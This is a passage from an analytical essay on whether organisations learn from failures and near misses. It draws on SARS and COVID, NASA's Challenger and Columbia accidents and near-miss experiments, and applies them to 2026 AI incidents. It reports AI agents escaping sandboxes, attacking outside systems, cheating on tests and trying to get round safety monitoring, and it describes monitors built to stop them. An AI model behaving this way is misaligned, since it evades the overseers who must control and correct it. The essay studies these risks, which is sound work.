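But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the standard method on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, so there was no learning to find. They ran the usual regression, which included counts of both past successes and past failures. In one data set, each past failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times, and the method kept producing evidence of learning that had not occurred.

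Part of the problem is how past failures are counted. The attempts that come after exactly two failures must be a run of successes ending in the third failure, because that failure raises the count to three. Nearly every group of attempts with the same number of past failures follows this pattern. The failure comes after the most successes, so successes appear to cause failures. Because the overall failure rate is flat, the regression has to offset this by making past failures appear to reduce later ones, which looks like learning.

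Bennett and Snyder then applied the standard method to real data on more than 111,000 American liver transplants. It found strong learning from patients' deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as the one the method produced from random numbers. A safer method, which checks the next few operations after a death, found no clear learning. If anything, a death within a day of surgery slightly raised the risk for the next patient at the same hospital.

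Madsen and Desai's main result, that organisations learn from failure and hardly at all from success, is close to what this flaw would produce. Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted it, because the rocket study used extra controls and discounted older experience, which may reduce the problem. Still, the 89 per cent figure is weak evidence. When Bennett and Snyder's paper won a prize in 2026, the judges wrote that without such corrections, close studies of individual organisations are more informative than the large data sets (quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*).

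Those close studies are mostly discouraging. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but they said 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy, which gives employees a good reason not to report failures. Even the lessons that do get through may not last. *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (University of Colorado Denver Business School, 2016) describes research by David Chandler and two colleagues, who found that a crisis makes companies concentrate on safety, but that they gradually return to efficiency and innovation.

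### SARS, MERS and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough test of whether people learn more from suffering harm themselves than from watching others suffer it. Seventeen years earlier, the related virus that causes SARS had infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770. It hit some places hard and barely affected others.

Taiwan had 346 probable cases of SARS, and the authorities sealed one Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. Afterwards Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics, strengthened its disease-control law and kept stocks of masks. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers arriving from the city. Taiwan's vice-president at the time was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS, so the government still had some first-hand experience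 of that outbreak.

South Korea is a more useful case because it had both kinds of experience. In 2003 it watched SARS spread through its neighbours but had only three probable cases itself, and it founded a disease-control agency the next year. In 2015 a traveller brought home MERS, another coronavirus disease. MERS spread through crowded hospitals, which the government at first refused to name, and killed 38 of the 186 people infected. Watching SARS had evidently not prepared the country very well.

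After MERS, South Korea let investigators use phone and card records to trace infected people, and required the government to publish where patients had been. It also created a quick way to approve new tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had four confirmed COVID cases, officials asked companies to develop tests and approved the first about a week later. In the United States, the government's test kits were faulty, and many laboratories had to wait until the end of February for permission to use their own tests.

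| Place | Earlier outbreak | Reported COVID deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 SARS cases | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 1 SARS case | 5 |
| South Korea | 186 MERS cases | 18 |
| Canada | 251 SARS cases | About 410 |
| United States | 27 SARS cases | About 1,050 |

Canada and New Zealand are exceptions to an otherwise consistent pattern. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which held inquiries and created a national public health agency. But in 2019 the government closed a warehouse and threw out about two million masks that had expired five years earlier. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and still kept Covid-19 deaths very low by closing its borders and locking down early. It learned from other countries, but they were facing the same virus only a few weeks ahead of it.

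China's experience is even stronger evidence against the idea that institutions learn from harm. After having the most SARS cases of any country, China built a national computer system so that hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But in December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan didn't use it to report the first COVID-19 cases, and local officials controlled what information reached higher authorities.

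There are other explanations for the success of Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control who came in. People in both places were already used to wearing masks. Taiwan would also have been inclined to distrust Beijing's reassurances even without SARS. And the table stops at the end of 2020, which makes Taiwan's record look better than it would over a longer period. Taiwan was slow to vaccinate, and an outbreak in 2021 killed more than 800 people, though this was still few by international standards.

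The comparison within South Korea avoids many of these problems, because geography and habits changed little between 2015 and 2020. It is the best reason here to think that institutions learn more from being harmed than from watching others be harmed. But it covers only one country, and officials there also had five more years to improve.

Outbreaks abroad attracted attention in Congress, but not in proportion to the number of people infected. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often members of Congress mentioned new diseases between 1995 and 2020. About eight extra human cases of bird flu were associated with a 32 per cent rise in mentions, while about 685 extra cases of SARS were associated with a rise of only 16 per cent. Congress evidently gave COVID plenty of attention, passing 11 laws on it between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues judged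 that all of these laws dealt with the immediate effects of the pandemic and none tried to prevent another. They were writing early in the crisis, when relief was a reasonable priority.

### The case that warnings change little

The later record made some people much more pessimistic. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that the pandemic was a practice run for AI and that governments had failed it. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. He believed that very few researchers were behind this work, that public money paid for much of it, and that there was little commercial interest in keeping it going. If a pandemic that killed millions could not get governments to restrict this research, he argued, a smaller warning would not get them to restrict AI, where companies have enormous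 sums at stake and the danger is harder to explain. He wrote that he and others had managed to do approximately nothing, despite a "valiant effort".

The people who replied to Soares disagreed about what had gone wrong. One pointed out that President Biden's original spending plan included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped it because hardly any voters demanded it. Another, who had worked on policy in Britain, had found the government there surprisingly easy to influence. An American with policy experience noted that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so two years was too soon to give up.

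The best answer to Soares is that governments' competence varies from problem to problem. They can do a hard thing well and an easier one badly, depending on who is affected, whether a solution exists and how clearly the danger is defined. One reply listed the September 11 attacks, the Year 2000 computer bug, the programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and the tracking of asteroids. These examples show that governments can act on a warning. But companies had their own reasons to fix the Year 2000 bug, and tracking asteroids is cheap and nobody objects to it. None of the four required a government to hold back a profitable industry at home, whereas the Oil Pollution Act and Germany's nuclear phase-out did.

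The history of gain-of-function research is more complicated than Soares's argument suggests. In summer 2014, workers at an American government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill. In October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Minor incidents had quickly produced a strong rule. The government lifted the pause three years later, when it introduced a review process for such projects.

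The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the pessimistic argument in more detail. Laboratories had leaked dangerous germs fairly regularly before 2020, and experts had asked for stricter rules. The supplement argues that after COVID, even a small chance that a laboratory had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. It says that gain-of-function research was still continuing "largely unfettered" around the world in August 2025, and that partisanship may have made the issue harder to solve, but a note adds that the US government had become inclined to stop paying for the research. President Trump had ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in May 2025, more than five years into the pandemic.

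This history supports a narrower version of Soares's claim. Warnings have led the United States to restrict the research twice, once for three years and once after a long delay, but they have not led to lasting worldwide rules. That record is discouraging if AI safety requires such rules, but less so if action by the United States alone would help a great deal.

COVID was also an unusually bad warning about laboratories because, despite the great harm it did, nobody could show that a laboratory had caused it. A framework published on LessWrong, an internet forum with many readers who worry about AI, helps to separate the harm an event does from the evidence of what caused it. It lists eight conditions for a warning to produce an effective response. The event has to be likely to happen, early enough to leave time to respond, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI,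 and it has to turn them against AI development instead of making them want more AI for protection. Somebody also needs to have a legitimate policy ready.

In the framework, visceral harm is distinct from technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack drew little attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline, and its operator shut the pipeline down. The attack did no physical damage, but the White House soon got involved because of queues at petrol stations.

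Judged by six of these conditions, the July breach was in some ways a better warning than COVID.

| Condition | COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories | The July breach as a warning about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | Yes, millions died | Barely, since nobody was hurt |
| Sudden | Partly, as it spread over weeks | Yes |
| Unexpected | For most people | For most people, though AI researchers had predicted such things |
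| Clear cause | No, the origin is still in dispute | Yes, OpenAI confirmed its role |
| Turns people against the activity | Partly, but much of the anger was about lockdowns | Partly, but it also strengthened the case for AI in cyber defence |
| Policy ready | For US funding, but not for a worldwide ban | For testing and reporting, but not for slowing development |

These ratings are judgement calls, and no one has systematically tested the framework against past events. It also defines success narrowly, as restraint on AI development. A warning that led every company to isolate its tests properly would fail the condition about turning people against AI, even though defenders would clearly have learned from it.

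The condition that a policy be ready has the most historical support, since it fits the cases of oil, German reactors and the 2014 pause. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point about individuals. Its author reacted to ChatGPT at once, after years of working out what a talking computer would imply, and says most of the change had happened before ChatGPT's release. In this account, other warnings failed because even experts couldn't agree on what they were seeing.

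Disagreement of that kind also limits an otherwise hopeful argument. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* says that catching a model subverting security would be warning enough, provided that only a misaligned attempt to escape could explain its actions. The July agents did get around security, but they were trying to cheat on a test, which is a fairly good explanation for people who want a less alarming one.

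The pessimists accept that a small AI disaster could bring a harsh response. The supplement's example is the American invasion of Iraq, a country that had little to do with the September 11 attacks. Some officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The supplement concludes that people who want limits on AI should prepare now. It also warns that companies might use a disaster to argue for smarter AI, claiming that a more capable system would not have made the mistake.

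### What changed after July 2026

AI companies responded first, because they could act alone. By the end of August, Anthropic had software monitoring its internal hacking tests as they ran. If a model tries to break out, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also paused its riskier training for several weeks to build a similar monitor, and some of that training was still on hold. Anthropic asked outside organisations to follow new rules when testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. For example, they should check that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable.

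Anthropic had already taken some of its most expensive safety measures of the year when the July incidents happened. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. It said it did this because its latest model would attract well-resourced attackers and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. That same month it stopped all changes to its training environments for about four weeks, largely because it was producing them faster than it could check them. At least one company, then, acted on problems it foresaw before they caused harm outside the company.

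Slowing down a whole industry is harder. A company that slows down alone may lose customers. Anthropic said in August that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace development together, as soon as possible, and that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination. The word "lawful" matters because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so companies that agree to slow down together may face legal action.

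*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

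Focusing-event theory would predict this problem. The breach drew attention to the danger, and some politicians and executives wanted to act, but nobody had a legal mechanism for coordinated pacing ready. Reporting rules were in a better position because several states had already passed them.

Governments have made promises too. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement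 after the talks included that agreement.

An incident channel between two governments could be valuable, because an AI system that escaped in one country might reach the other's computers and look like an attack. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

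| Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's live monitoring of its hacking tests | In force since August |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Outside hacking tests resumed under them |
| Federal practices for handling AI incidents | Published in October, but voluntary |
| Coordinated pacing between companies | Proposed, and the subject of a lawsuit |
| US–China incident channel | Announced in September |
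| Broad federal AI law | More likely after the elections, but not passed |

The November midterm elections may matter more than any of these. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue and predicts that the new Congress will put it at the top of its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

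The summer's incidents deserve little of the credit. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children using chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly.

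Voters' other worries could still help people who want rules about escapes, because less popular provisions can pass as part of a popular bill on electricity prices or children's safety. But Congress might also address those worries instead of escapes. If it cut data centres' electricity use and restricted chatbots for children, it could truthfully say it had acted on AI, even if it had done nothing to stop an agent from leaving its sandbox.

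Any such law would also need President Trump's signature. If Congress takes as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a law responding to the July breach would pass in December 2027.

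## When repeated incidents come to look normal or reassuring

By December 2027 AI companies will probably have disclosed many more incidents, most of which did little harm. People can make two mistakes about a run of harmless incidents. They may get used to them, so that a team that spent a week on its first sandbox escape spends only an hour on its twentieth. Or they may count each escape as a test that the defences passed, reasoning that the safeguards must be good enough because nobody came to harm.

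The two mistakes often occur together but need different remedies. People who have grown used to escapes have stopped paying attention, and a reminder of what an escape could do may be enough to correct that. Those who feel reassured are paying attention but have drawn the wrong conclusion, so further harmless escapes will make them more confident. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, uses the standard names for these errors: normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from safe limits because nothing bad has yet followed, and outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out.

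### What to infer from a harmless escape

Reassurance is sometimes justified. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company thinks its defences are equally likely to be strong or weak. An escape can end in three ways, and the table gives the probability of each. The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever possibility made the observed ending more likely.

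| How the escape ends | Probability if defences are strong | Probability if defences are weak | Chance that defences are strong, given this ending | Chance that the next escape does serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence stops it | 95% | 30% | 76% | 5.6% |
| It stops by luck | 4% | 50% | 7% | 18.6% |
| It does serious harm | 1% | 20% | 5% | 19.1% |

For the first row, 95 ÷ (95 + 30) = 76 per cent, and 0.76 × 1% + 0.24 × 20% = 5.6 per cent.

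Before the escape, the company should put the chance of serious harm from any one escape at 10.5 per cent, halfway between 1 and 20 per cent. If a monitor catches the agent, the estimate should fall by almost half. But if the agent stops only because its session times out, the estimate should rise nearly as much as it would after serious harm. A manager who hears only that no harm followed can't tell whether a monitor caught the agent or its session timed out, and should lower the estimate only slightly, to 9.5 per cent.

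By this reasoning, Anthropic's four break-ins offered very little reassurance, because no defence stopped any of them.

An escape is evidence about the defences too, even if one of them stops it. Suppose strong defences let an agent escape in 5 per cent of years and weak ones in 50 per cent. The company's estimate of the chance of serious harm in a year then starts at about 5 per cent, and should rise to 7.6 per cent after a defence stops an escape. It rises because weak defences are ten times as likely to allow an escape, which outweighs strong defences being about three times as likely to stop one. Testers cause a staged escape themselves, so only the catch is evidence about the defences, and it should lower the estimate.

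### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The engineers expected no damage to the rings, but gas eroded one on the second flight, in 1981. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who reconstructed the history from NASA's records, thinks the response to this damage mattered most. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) explains that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters analysed the erosion, decided that a second ring would seal the joint if the first failed, and accepted the damage. When slightly worse damage appeared, they used that decision as a precedent and compared the new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

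The evidence was easy to discount. Sometimes engineers found and corrected a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and the next few flights showed no damage. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three freezing nights and returned with the worst ring damage so far. Engineers thought Florida was unlikely to have such a cold spell again, so nobody hurried to test how the rings behaved in the cold.

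By the middle of 1985, the rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had predicted that NASA's new procedure for positioning the rings would cause more erosion, so when more erosion appeared, they took it as reassuring evidence that they understood the joint.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was colder than for any previous launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C). They had a few hours to prepare their case for a conference call between 34 people at three sites, and they didn't check one another's charts. One chart showed that the warmest launch had also had damage, which weakened their argument about cold. They had also used some of the same data earlier to recommend launching.

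NASA's booster managers attacked the analysis. Thiokol asked for a private discussion, in which four of its managers overruled the engineers. When the call resumed and NASA asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Thiokol's engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had expected a cancellation, or that the most senior booster official had been listing whom to call to stop the launch. Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

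Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's launch rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. She also found that the engineers who objected that night had recommended launching throughout the previous years. If the managers had believed the cold was dangerous, they could have waited for the afternoon, when warmer weather was forecast. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake that came more from conformity than from misconduct. Hiring conscientious people may therefore not prevent the same drift.

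Her account is limited because she started from a disaster. Shuttles came back from every flight with unexpected damage, and most of the damage NASA accepted was presumably harmless. NASA also stopped flying when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. So accepting an anomaly can't always be wrong. NASA's error was accepting this one before anyone understood its cause.

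### The same pattern 17 years later

NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger. It moved or retired the managers involved, reviewed its list of critical parts, created a new safety office and let engineers attend every level of launch review. The redesigned booster joint never caused another accident. But NASA lost Columbia in February 2003, after a piece of foam had struck it during launch.

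The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that decisions about foam had followed the same course as those about O-rings. The shuttle's specifications did not allow foam to hit it, but after the first strikes caused only minor damage, NASA began treating them as a maintenance job. Engineers classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within their past experience. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence. When a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters in October 2002, managers gave it a lower status than earlier events, and later moved the deadline for corrective action past Columbia's flight.

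While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, though only the pictures could have shown that need. NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but here it asked them to prove that it was unsafe, as it had with Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch in 1986.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, had compared such launches to Russian roulette. The board thought the comparison was unfair, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's managers thought they were handling a nuisance.

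The board's agreement with Vaughan is less independent than it looks, because she worked on its staff and the relevant chapter uses her terms. But NASA's own documents record the downgraded classifications and missed deadlines, so the parallel doesn't rest on her theory alone.

*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter comparing the accidents, explains why the reforms didn't last. The new safety office lacked the direct authority that the Challenger investigators had recommended. Local safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Budget cuts then reduced the safety staff, and successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. The reforms also reassured managers, who believed that an agency that had changed so much couldn't repeat its mistake.

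The 87 missions NASA flew between the two accidents without a major incident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every mission had a 1 per cent chance of destruction, 87 successes in a row would still happen about 42 per cent of the time (0.99⁸⁷ ≈ 0.42). At 2 per cent, it would happen 17 per cent of the time. The actual loss rate was two in 113 flights, which is close to 2 per cent.

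Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes a NASA lunch after the second investigation where a woman burst into tears and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again". This history weakens the case that early AI incidents would make defenders safer. After seven deaths and a presidential inquiry, a far stronger warning than any AI developers have had, NASA fixed the part that failed but kept judging anomalies the same way.

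### Experiments with near misses

NASA's history can't show how much of this came from schedules and budgets and how much from the way people ordinarily think. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied individual judgement more directly in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about the manager of a space mission and rated his performance. The mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck, depending on the version. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, even though luck had decided it. They rated him about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

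In the next experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to risk its wheels by driving on. The students' payoffs depended on how they ran the rover. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on the chance of failure, but only some participants read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose to drive on more often.

Dillon and Tinsley favoured the explanation that a near miss makes people feel safer without changing the calculated odds. They also considered a Bayesian explanation, in which people could reasonably take surviving earlier hazards as a sign that the official failure estimate was too high. In related experiments with hurricanes, people who learned of past near misses were less willing to buy flood insurance.

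In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin then varied the kind of near miss people heard about. The settings were evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants differed in how much real experience they had with such hazards. In some versions the near miss looked like a disaster that didn't happen, and in others like one that almost happened.

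| What people heard | How they tended to read it | What they tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A past hazard that did no harm | The system can cope | More risk and fewer precautions |
| A past hazard with clear signs that disaster was close | The system is vulnerable | Less risk and more precautions |

So a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on whether they notice how close it came to disaster. This fits a later study by Dillon and Tinsley, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), in which people who heard about a harmless near miss took less protective action than people who heard about no near miss or about one that included obvious harm.

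Most of these decisions were hypothetical, none involved AI, and the studies come from one small circle of researchers. Field evidence from airlines makes the finding more credible. *Airline Safety Improvement through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used the records of American carriers from 1990 to 2007 to test whether each airline became safer after different kinds of event. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

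The study used regressions on past experience, so it may share some of the problems that Bennett and Snyder found in research on learning from failure. Those problems would explain the apparent learning from accidents more easily than they would explain the difference between obvious and subtle near misses.

For AI, this suggests that people learn more from events like the Hugging Face breach, which had a victim and a dramatic story, than from subtle ones like the June takeover of OpenAI's internal server. On-call staff let that test continue. Subtle events will usually be more common than dramatic ones.

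### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Defenders could treat every odd event as a near disaster, but frequent alarms may wear people out. Research on weather warnings gives some support to both the approach and the concern.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where that share was higher, even after allowing for the strength of the storm and the number of people in its path. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The obvious explanation is that people in those places had stopped taking shelter, though the study did not measure how people responded to warnings.

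Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found little sign that false alarms changed how people responded to later hurricane warnings. In the summer of 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, residents faced the same choice about Hurricane Fran, which also missed them. Few said that the first false alarm had affected their decision about Fran. They mostly judged the danger for themselves, using several sources.

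Differences between hurricanes and tornadoes may explain the results. People can follow a hurricane on television for days, and when it misses their state they can see what it does to the next, so the false alarm is also a visible near miss. A tornado warning gives people minutes, and when nothing happens they can't tell whether the danger was ever real. The studies also measured different things, which matters because people may not know, or may not admit, that a false alarm affected them.

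Alerts inside an AI company are more like tornado warnings, because they are frequent and someone who dismisses one usually never finds out whether the alert was correct. Public incidents are more like hurricanes, because outsiders can read about what happened to the affected company. If the comparison holds, engineers are likely to tire of alerts well before the public tires of news about AI escapes.

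False alarms also make near misses harder to recognise. Engineers Ireland describes how drivers complained for years that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning, before a fatal crash in 2009. Tinsley and her colleagues regard each complaint as a near miss, but federal investigators later concluded that many of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Toyota had to pick out the real complaints from a much larger number that looked the same.

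### Whether anyone would recognise a warning

In 2023, the Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened Seth Lazar. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the public's reaction to argue that people are wrong to wait for a clear warning about AI.

The argument starts from the premise that a warning shot does no serious harm, since otherwise people would call it a disaster. An AI system's early attempts to deceive or threaten people will therefore look clumsy, perhaps adorable, like a small child announcing that he is going to kill you. Adults laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has a similar reason for confidence about AI systems.

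One observer can therefore see a warning where another sees a small, fixable bug. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who promise to worry after a warning shot are only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Meanwhile, they get used to each new example. Microsoft patched Sydney, users turned its threats into songs and jokes, and when later models showed a similar personality, it no longer seemed new.

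Gwern's argument works well against people who never say what they would count as a warning, but it is weaker against those who specify this in advance. For instance, a company could write down that it will stop all hacking tests if an agent reaches an outside organisation's servers. Engineers might still disagree about what the event meant, but they couldn't easily deny that it had happened.

The near-miss experiments also give more reason for hope than Gwern does, since people became more cautious when they could see how close the disaster had been. The response to the July breach differed from the response to Sydney, because Anthropic began searching its own records within two days. But the breach had a real victim, so by Gwern's definition it may have been a small disaster rather than a warning shot.

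### Signs of drift at AI companies

Anthropic has disclosed a less dramatic problem: human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in training for longer. Training environments are simulated tasks on which models practise, and Anthropic uses software to flag faulty ones, such as tasks a model can win by cheating. During its pause in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only once it had fixed them.

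This looks like normalisation of deviance, but the reviewers may simply have been overworked that spring, or their criteria for dismissing a flag may have been too loose. Anthropic hasn't published how many correct flags they dismissed or what reasons they gave. The company says it is now tightening the criteria.

A single faulty training environment looks harmless, much as a single eroded ring did. Anthropic tested the combined effect of many by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows why flags should be judged together, though it used a high concentration of bad environments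 and so doesn't show how much harm a few dismissed flags would do.

Anthropic's earlier knowledge of its models' faults is a closer parallel with NASA. When Anthropic named biased reasoning and recklessness as causes of its break-ins, it mentioned that it had described both faults in earlier system cards. It had published them but had not removed them. NASA, too, had thoroughly documented its damaged O-rings. Publishing a fault is much better than hiding it, and no developer can wait for a perfect model. But once a fault has appeared in several reports, developers may accept it as a known feature of the product without deciding how much of it would be too much.

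Anthropic has sometimes acted on small warning signs. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun addressing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The increase is some evidence against drift, since a company that took every survived incident as good news would have left the rating alone or lowered it. It is hard to know how strong that evidence is, because people can come to use a word like "low" for greater risks over the years. A probability, or a list of events that would force the next increase, would be harder to reinterpret.

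There is less evidence from outside the AI companies. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reported for TechRadar that the agents had affected the firms' business or customers. The article is tagged with Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. A vendor that pays for a survey like this has an interest in frightening results. Even an honest survey's results would depend on how respondents understood "gone rogue". They might count a chatbot that offered the wrong discount as well as an agent that broke into another company.

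Such headlines could also encourage the drift they seem to warn about. If half of all firms have had a rogue agent and are still in business, a reader could reasonably conclude that rogue agents aren't very dangerous.

### Recording how close each event came

A company can counter false reassurance by recording what stopped each event and what would have happened otherwise. The British incident of July 2026 shows what such a record might contain.

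| Question | Entry for the British incident |
|---|---|
| What was the original limit? | No unsanctioned actions against outsiders |
| What happened? | 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| What ended it? | Security staff noticed unusual data and stopped every run |
| What further failure would have caused serious harm? | The maintainer of a public software project accepting malicious code |
| Would it happen again? | In simulated reruns, Mythos 5 usually attacked again, even when it had evidence that the maintainer was a real person |

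Unlike NASA, AI developers can rerun an incident many times in simulation to estimate how often the model would have gone further. If an agent stopped by itself in the real event but continues in 90 of 100 reruns, developers should record the event as luck. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulation matches the real event, but it is still more informative than the real outcome alone.

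The record should include the original limit, because otherwise people compare each event with the last one they tolerated. Sometimes the limit is too strict and the company should relax it, but it should do so openly and after finding out why the events happened. The relaxed limit should expire unless someone renews it. At NASA, each accepted event became the baseline for judging the next, without anyone deciding to change the standard.

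Dismissed alerts need a separate check. A company could give a random sample of them to fresh reviewers who don't know what the first ones decided. If the company dismissed 1,000 alerts in a quarter and the second reviewers found that 5 in a sample of 100 pointed to real problems, it probably dismissed about 50 such alerts that quarter. NASA did something similar after the Columbia accident, when it set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring problems that engineers had already judged safe. Vaughan doubted that the centre would have enough influence to overturn those judgements.

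Independence therefore matters as much as record-keeping. The Columbia board wanted a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw similar lessons for AI from Challenger and from the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose makers and operators discounted early reports of injuries. They recommend senior safety staff, honest self-examination after near misses, and rewards for habitual critics. They reject the focus on hypothetical future AI that motivates much of the worry about rogue systems. Like Khlaaf, they look first to ordinary safety engineering. Their advice would be useful whether or not that focus is justified.

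What leaders say also seems to matter. Design World describes research at NASA, co-written by Peter Madsen, which found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasised the project's significance. An AI company's managers can fairly easily say that safety comes first, but their staff will also notice whether they delay a release for it.

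Judging by the experiments, vivid descriptions of what nearly happened should help people recognize the danger in subtle events. But if a company describes every misconfigured test as a narrow escape from catastrophe, its engineers will soon discount the descriptions, as people discount tornado warnings after false alarms. It would do better to save them for events that ended safely only by luck. Nobody yet knows how well such descriptions work in a group. Crisis Response Journal points out that past near misses may have reassured some members of a team and frightened others, and that researchers haven't established whose view prevails. Until they do, it makes sense for each person to write down an estimate of the danger before the meeting starts. If people had done this before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers and the NASA staff who expected a cancellation would have learned that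 they agreed.

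## Whether defences built against weak systems hold against stronger ones

A company can notice an escape, diagnose it correctly and take it seriously, and still build a defence that works only on the model that escaped. Developers release stronger models every few months, so the defences they built after the summer of 2026 will soon face newer, more capable systems. Carry-over is the degree to which a defence built against one system still works against a more capable one. If carry-over is low, even repeated success against weak systems is little evidence that defenders can stop a stronger one.

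### What each defence depends on

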